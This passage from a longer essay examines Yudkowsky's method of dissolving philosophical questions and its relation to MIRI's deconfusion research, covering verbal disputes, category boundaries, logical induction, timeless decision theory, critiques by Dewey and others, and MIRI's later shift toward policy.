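White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help much, because each of the main positions on consciousness can offer its own account of why people report a problem, and he sees no way to tell which is correct. He is probably too pessimistic about the science, since experiments could at least rule out some mechanisms. But his argument does point to a difference from the tree case. Albert and Barry agree that there are vibrations and no hearer, while illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness exists.

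People still link to Yudkowsky's essay when they discuss the moral status of AI, for example in *Cooperationism* (February 2026), a draft of a moral framework that doesn't require consciousness, and *Do you need consciousness to matter?* (April 2026), which is about large language models. Doing without an answer about consciousness may be sensible, but it doesn't dissolve the question.

### Whales, fish and better boundaries

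Disputes about categories aren't always empty. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers proposes a test he calls the method of elimination, in which the two sides stop using the disputed word and look for something they still disagree about. People arguing over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. If they are arguing over whether Pluto is a planet, they may find nothing left to disagree about. Chalmers allows one exception, for words so basic that nobody could state the disagreement without them. "Good" would be an example in a language with no other moral terms.

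Even a dispute that is only about a word can matter, because whether an act counts as "murder" or "torture", or a relationship as a "marriage", affects how courts and the public treat people. Diagnosing a philosophical dispute as merely verbal also has consequences, since the right response is then to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*.

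Scott Alexander and Zack Davis, a blogger who writes about the philosophy of categories, disagreed about how freely people may draw the boundaries of categories. In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), Alexander argues that the ancient Hebrews weren't wrong to count whales as fish. Their word, *dag*, grouped animals by where they live, which is useful to somebody organizing boats and nets. Biologists group animals by ancestry because they have other purposes. Alexander concludes that neither grouping is false, and he applies this to gender. Since the facts don't settle how to define "man" or "woman", he thinks people may choose the definition that does transgender people the most good.

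Davis replied in *The Categories Were Made for Man to Make Predictions* (2018) that categories are useful because features cluster together in the world, so a boundary that cuts across the clusters makes a word less informative. For example, if a factory has 50 bleggs, 98% of which contain vanadium, and 50 rubes, 2% of which do, knowing that an object is a "blegg" makes vanadium 98% likely. If the factory calls half of the rubes "bleggs" as well, the figure falls to 66%, because on average only 49.5 of the 75 objects in the enlarged group contain vanadium.

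Davis is right that this is a real drawback, and it qualifies Yudkowsky's account of the central unit. Studying thousands of other eggs will show which feature weights predict well, even though looking harder at one strange egg won't show how much weight each feature should have. Alexander can accept this, since his fishermen also choose a category for what they can infer from it. Davis and Alexander disagree about whether kindness can be a reason to accept a category that predicts less well in some respects. That question remains when both stop using the word "woman", so by Chalmers's test it isn't merely verbal.

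### How much of it was new?

Philosophers have examined the sources of their intuitions more than *How An Algorithm Feels* suggests. In it, Yudkowsky and Nesov repeat a remark by Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, that conventional philosophers are remarkably bad at understanding where their intuitions come from. But Chalmers traces the strategy of explaining away intuitions about the mind to Hobbes, Hume, Spinoza and Kant. Kant attributed the sense that the self is a simple substance to a "transcendental illusion". In 1987 Chalmers himself argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about it.

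Ludwig Wittgenstein, Yudkowsky's best-known predecessor on words, pointed out that no set of conditions defines "game". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that people impose a definition suited to their goals when they use such a category, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a disguised query. He also wanted philosophical problems to disappear completely. But he looked for their source in how people use language, and he did not want philosophy to become the kind of theory of mental mechanisms that Yudkowsky wants.

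The method of elimination is closer to another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Taboo Your Words* (2008), which tells people to continue an argument without using the troublesome word. Chalmers notes that people already used the method. His first example comes from William James, who in 1907 described a quarrel over whether a man who circles a tree, while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, has gone round the squirrel. James settled it by separating two senses of "go round". This is also the usual diagnosis of the falling tree dispute, and it has the same gap in both cases.

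Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, tried to connect Yudkowsky's posts with academic work. In *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), he listed both the essay on the tree and *Dissolving the Question* among the posts with less obvious academic parallels. He named works by Shafir (1998) and Talbot (2009) as earlier discussions of turning philosophical problems into questions about cognitive mechanisms. He thought most of the content was probably original, but told a reader that he hadn't searched very hard for precedents. One commenter complained that LessWrong treated free will as solved because of blog posts that merely explained compatibilism, the old view that free will and determinism can both be true.

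The general idea was therefore not new. Yudkowsky's more distinctive contributions are the comparison of two networks and the demand for a step-by-step mechanism. His own explanation of the tree dispute doesn't yet fully meet that demand, because the experiments don't show that people have the wiring he drew.

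## What did MIRI's deconfusion research take from the method, and what came of it?

MIRI's researchers share the worry about confused thinking that is behind Yudkowsky's method. Their remedy is deconfusion, which Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, defined in MIRI's *2018 Update* as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". They study AI systems, and none of their research depends on whether human brains have the wiring that Yudkowsky drew in 2008.

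His example is infinity. At the age of ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts worked out by Georg Cantor and other mathematicians. Cantor counted two collections as equally large if their members pair off one to one. If eight new items are added to the front of the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the old first item moves to ninth place, the second to tenth, and everything still has a place, so 8 plus this kind of infinity is the same infinity. Subtracting infinity from both sides isn't allowed, because "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Taking all the whole numbers away from the whole numbers leaves nothing, taking away the even ones leaves infinitely many, and taking away everything above 8 leaves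 eight.

Soares points out that at twenty he wasn't a better mathematician than the best mathematicians of 1700. People can pass deconfusion on to others, and he thinks this is most of its value.

Soares wanted the same for the alignment problem, which is roughly how to make powerful AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go, reason only about a board, so nobody needs to worry that they will take over the world. Some of the difficulties seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares couldn't say what such reasoning requires. It can't require an accurate model, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world while believing that spirits filled the forest. He concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

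### Prices for unproved theorems

His main example of progress is logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what they already accept. For example, the definition of pi determines whether a very distant digit is a 7, so the probability has to be 0 or 1, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't tell which.

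The theory, which MIRI's researchers published in 2016, treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the market receives newly proved theorems and sets new prices, and computer programs trade at those prices. A program exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no reasonably fast program can exploit.

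Suppose the market keeps charging 40 cents for "this digit of pi is a 7", for digits too distant to calculate in time. A program that sells one share each time collects 40 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains about 30 cents a share on average. If the digits keep looking random, its gains grow without limit. A logical inductor can't allow that, so its price has to settle near 10 cents.

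Machine learning researchers don't use logical induction, and Soares says they aren't supposed to. He was excited because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. He also thinks it gives a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics. Logical induction is a real gain in understanding, and other people can check it because the definition is exact and the results come with proofs. But that doesn't settle whether it brings anyone closer to a safe AI system.

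### Where the two methods part

Both methods begin with a feeling that something is wrong. Soares says that if he had to explain "optimization" he would need to be careful not to talk nonsense, and he takes this as a sign that he is still confused. He and Yudkowsky also distrust quick answers. Soares's examples of confused remarks about AI risk from 1998 include "we could just unplug it" and the suggestion that intelligence is an incoherent concept. The second is much like declaring free will meaningless, which Yudkowsky thought stopped the inquiry too early.

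After that they differ. Yudkowsky explained the falling tree by describing the people who argue about it, whereas Cantor cleared up infinity without describing how children think about it. The 2008 method could also be used to explain the child's confusion. Subtraction has worked for every number the child has met, so the child expects it to work for infinity. This explanation may well be true, but it doesn't provide an arithmetic of infinite collections.

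The two methods also differ in that Yudkowsky wants no question left over, while Soares wants one that researchers can state precisely and then work on. The alignment problem would remain even if somebody explained perfectly why people find it confusing, because an AI system could still pursue the wrong goals.

### What the documents show about influence

Soares does not mention "How an Algorithm Feels From Inside" in his update. He does recommend *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of Yudkowsky's posts that includes the essay, as one of several starting points for newcomers. This shows that he valued the posts, but not that he based his research on them.

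The clearest link between the method and MIRI's research is in decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky listed what readers should know before trying to reconstruct his new theory of rational choice, including that their philosophical intuitions are how some particular cognitive algorithm "feels from inside". Soares later counted the theory among MIRI's successes at deconfusion.

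In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) developed the theory around Newcomb's Problem. A being that predicts people's choices very reliably offers someone two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the being predicted that the person would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Causal decision theorists say to take both, because the contents are already fixed. Suppose the being has filled box B in 63 of 100 earlier games, and a causal decision theorist takes 63% as the chance that it is full. They expect $631,000 on average from both boxes and $630,000 from box B alone, so they take both. They get only $1,000, because the being predicted that choice and left box B empty.

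Yudkowsky's alternative starts from two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Someone who learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 knows that the Venus one does too, although neither affects the other, because both perform the same abstract calculation. Similarly, a person's choice and the being's prediction of it may be two runs of one computation. The person should therefore choose as if determining the result of both, which means taking only box B and collecting $1 million.

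In the same paper he asks why people feel that they can change the future. His answer is that people predict how their lives will go, act, and then predict something different. Because the prediction is about the future, the future itself seems to have changed. He uses the 2008 method here but doesn't cite the essay. Most of the paper builds a new way of making decisions, and explaining the feeling mainly removes an intuition that was an obstacle to it.

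The influence also ran from decision theory back to the dissolving of free will. Yudkowsky says he was already using timeless decision theory as "hidden background" when he wrote *Causality and Moral Responsibility* in 2008. He adds that anyone who combines the theory with his other posts will have no question left about free will, "without even a tiny trace of confusion".

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) shows MIRI staff later practising the method. Kwa spent a year on a small team that Soares loosely mentored, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. One of their exercises was to resolve free will. In it, Asher drives past a cliff and doesn't swerve. Asher felt able to swerve, but in a deterministic universe could not have done so. Kwa thought this was a muddle about the word "could". He later explained that if he had defined two senses of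 "could" and stopped there, as one might in an argument over whether a taco is a sandwich, he would have lost the insight. The aim was to keep both intuitions, work out what each assumes, arrive at Yudkowsky's view of free will, and then "go invent FDT" (functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory). Kwa found that the hardest part was having the intuitions in the first place.

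John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) shows how the two methods can combine, though here only the wording suggests a debt to the essay. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People give lower rankings to worlds where mass graves are in the news, so the AI concludes that they prefer genocides to go unreported. It makes this mistake because people care about things they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Wentworth asks what an agent's algorithm "feels like from the inside", and answers that these inferred things feel like real objects in the world. Some, such as trees, probably do match something real, while others, such as ghosts, don't. Yudkowsky might have stopped after explaining the feeling, but Wentworth goes on to ask which things in the world, if any, the inferred ones correspond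 to, and how an AI could tell.

### Handles, languages and translations

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, thought people associated deconfusion too closely with MIRI's kind of mathematics. In June 2021 he redefined it as dissolving confusion by reducing a topic to better-understood ideas, "with an application in mind". The application can be anything, including curiosity, but it determines which version of a concept is worth having.

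Infinity is a good example of this, though not one Shimi uses. Adding eight items to an endless list doesn't change how many items there are. It does change the arrangement if the eight come after the list, but not if they come before it. Mathematicians have one concept for how many things there are and another for the order they come in, and neither is what infinity "really" is.

Shimi sorts the products of deconfusion into three kinds. A handle is a definition or explanation that people can use directly, and it can be as rough as a list of examples. Researchers have to build a language when they lack the basic terms for a handle, and he gives several of MIRI's mathematical frameworks as examples. A translation connects the topic to a field that people already understand, so researchers may not need to build a language. He compares the three to writing a function in a program, designing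 the library it calls, and compiling one programming language into another.

He doesn't think confusion comes from lacking a mathematical model, since people think clearly about plenty of things they can't put into equations. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page lists a separate post he wrote two months later on the "traps of formalization". The danger of formalizing too early follows from his definition. An equation fixes one version of an idea, so researchers who haven't yet worked out what they need the idea for can end up proving theorems about the wrong version.

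Shimi also held his own account to this standard. He decided against presenting it as a finished deconfusion of "deconfusion", because it hadn't yet made the work easier.

### Can anyone tell whether it works?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded MIRI, had doubts before Soares wrote his update. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's attempts to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He estimated about a 20% chance that such work, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on. He then lowered this to about 10% because he thought other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of.

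Dewey knew of no case of anyone using a complete description of this kind to design or repair a real AI system. He also found few supporters among AI researchers, including the seven professors and one graduate student who had reviewed MIRI's papers for the foundation. Soares replied that basic theory helps in a more general way, much as Bayesian probability does in machine learning. He also compared mistakes in early AI design to programmers' decision in the early 1970s to have the C language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision was still causing security holes decades later.

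The comparison shows that small early choices can matter a great deal, but not that MIRI's theories would have revealed the bad ones. Dewey thought the theories were least likely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the day. Developers have since built the most capable systems by training large neural networks, which supports his view. Despite his doubts, he wanted the foundation to keep supporting the work at about the scale of MIRI at the time, partly because few others would do it.

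A lack of supporters is weaker evidence against MIRI's work in decision theory, where Dewey thought it had made a significant advance that most philosophers had overlooked. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who did examine the theory, published his referee's report on a paper about it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls many of Yudkowsky's blog posts gems but thinks the theory is wrong. He treats why academics have been slow to take it up as a separate question.

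Soares concedes that progress is hard to demonstrate, because a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once somebody states it. For the time being, outsiders had to rely mostly on abstract arguments. Researchers are left to rely on their own sense of having become clearer, which MIRI's record suggests isn't very reliable. In 2018 Soares wrote of the newest research that "none of us expect this research to die soon", because it kept opening up lines of inquiry that felt exciting, but two years later its leaders had largely given up on it.

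Kwa also worried that reasoning from first principles might not be enough without observation, and gave an example from biology. In the 1940s and 1950s, people tried to work out from first principles how living things pass on hereditary information. John von Neumann realized that the information must be digital, but researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. A reader replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had predicted in 1944 that the hereditary molecule would be an "aperiodic crystal", stable but not repetitive, and that this guided the people who found it. Both seem to be right. The researchers knew roughly what to look for from theory, but they would not have found it without the images, and researchers trying to clarify "agency" or "optimization" have no obvious equivalent to those images.

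Kaarel Hänni doubts that the work could ever be finished. In *confusion isn't going away* he argues that people become less confused about any particular question, but their interests grow with their understanding, so they keep turning to whatever still confuses them. He pictures understanding as a blob expanding in a space with a huge number of dimensions. Any given point ends up deep inside the blob as it grows, but most of the blob is always near its surface because the space has so many dimensions. In three dimensions, about 27% of a ball's volume lies within the outer tenth of its radius, and in a hundred dimensions more than 99.99% does.

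Hänni offers this more as a picture than a proof, and he still considers becoming less confused about particular things a central human project. His argument does little to undermine MIRI's plan, which was only to clear up enough confusion before anyone built dangerously powerful AI. But it does mean that researchers can't use running out of questions as the sign that they have done enough.

### What became of the programme

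The research that Soares had been hopeful about began in 2017. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and align more easily than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI kept most of the results private, partly because it feared they would help others build more powerful AI, so outsiders have never been able to judge them.

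In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive before the research could produce useful results. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

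This verdict covered only the 2017 project, not everything MIRI called deconfusion. MIRI's staff continued older theoretical work and published two new frameworks in the year of the verdict. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one.

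At the start of 2024 MIRI announced a larger change. It would probably prioritize policy and communication over research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that in the longer run research was what MIRI did best, and that its theoretical experience could help produce safety standards.

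Some people still do this kind of work, though fewer seem to call it deconfusion. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, last edited in May 2026, lists eight posts by Shimi from the summer of 2021, but only five by anyone from all of 2025, four of them by one writer, and none from 2026. The page includes only posts that somebody has labelled, so it probably misses a good deal. Wentworth's question about what our concepts refer to has lasted better than the label. People were still linking to it in 2026, in posts such as *A Test Suite for Concepts* in June and an August survey of open problems in alignment.
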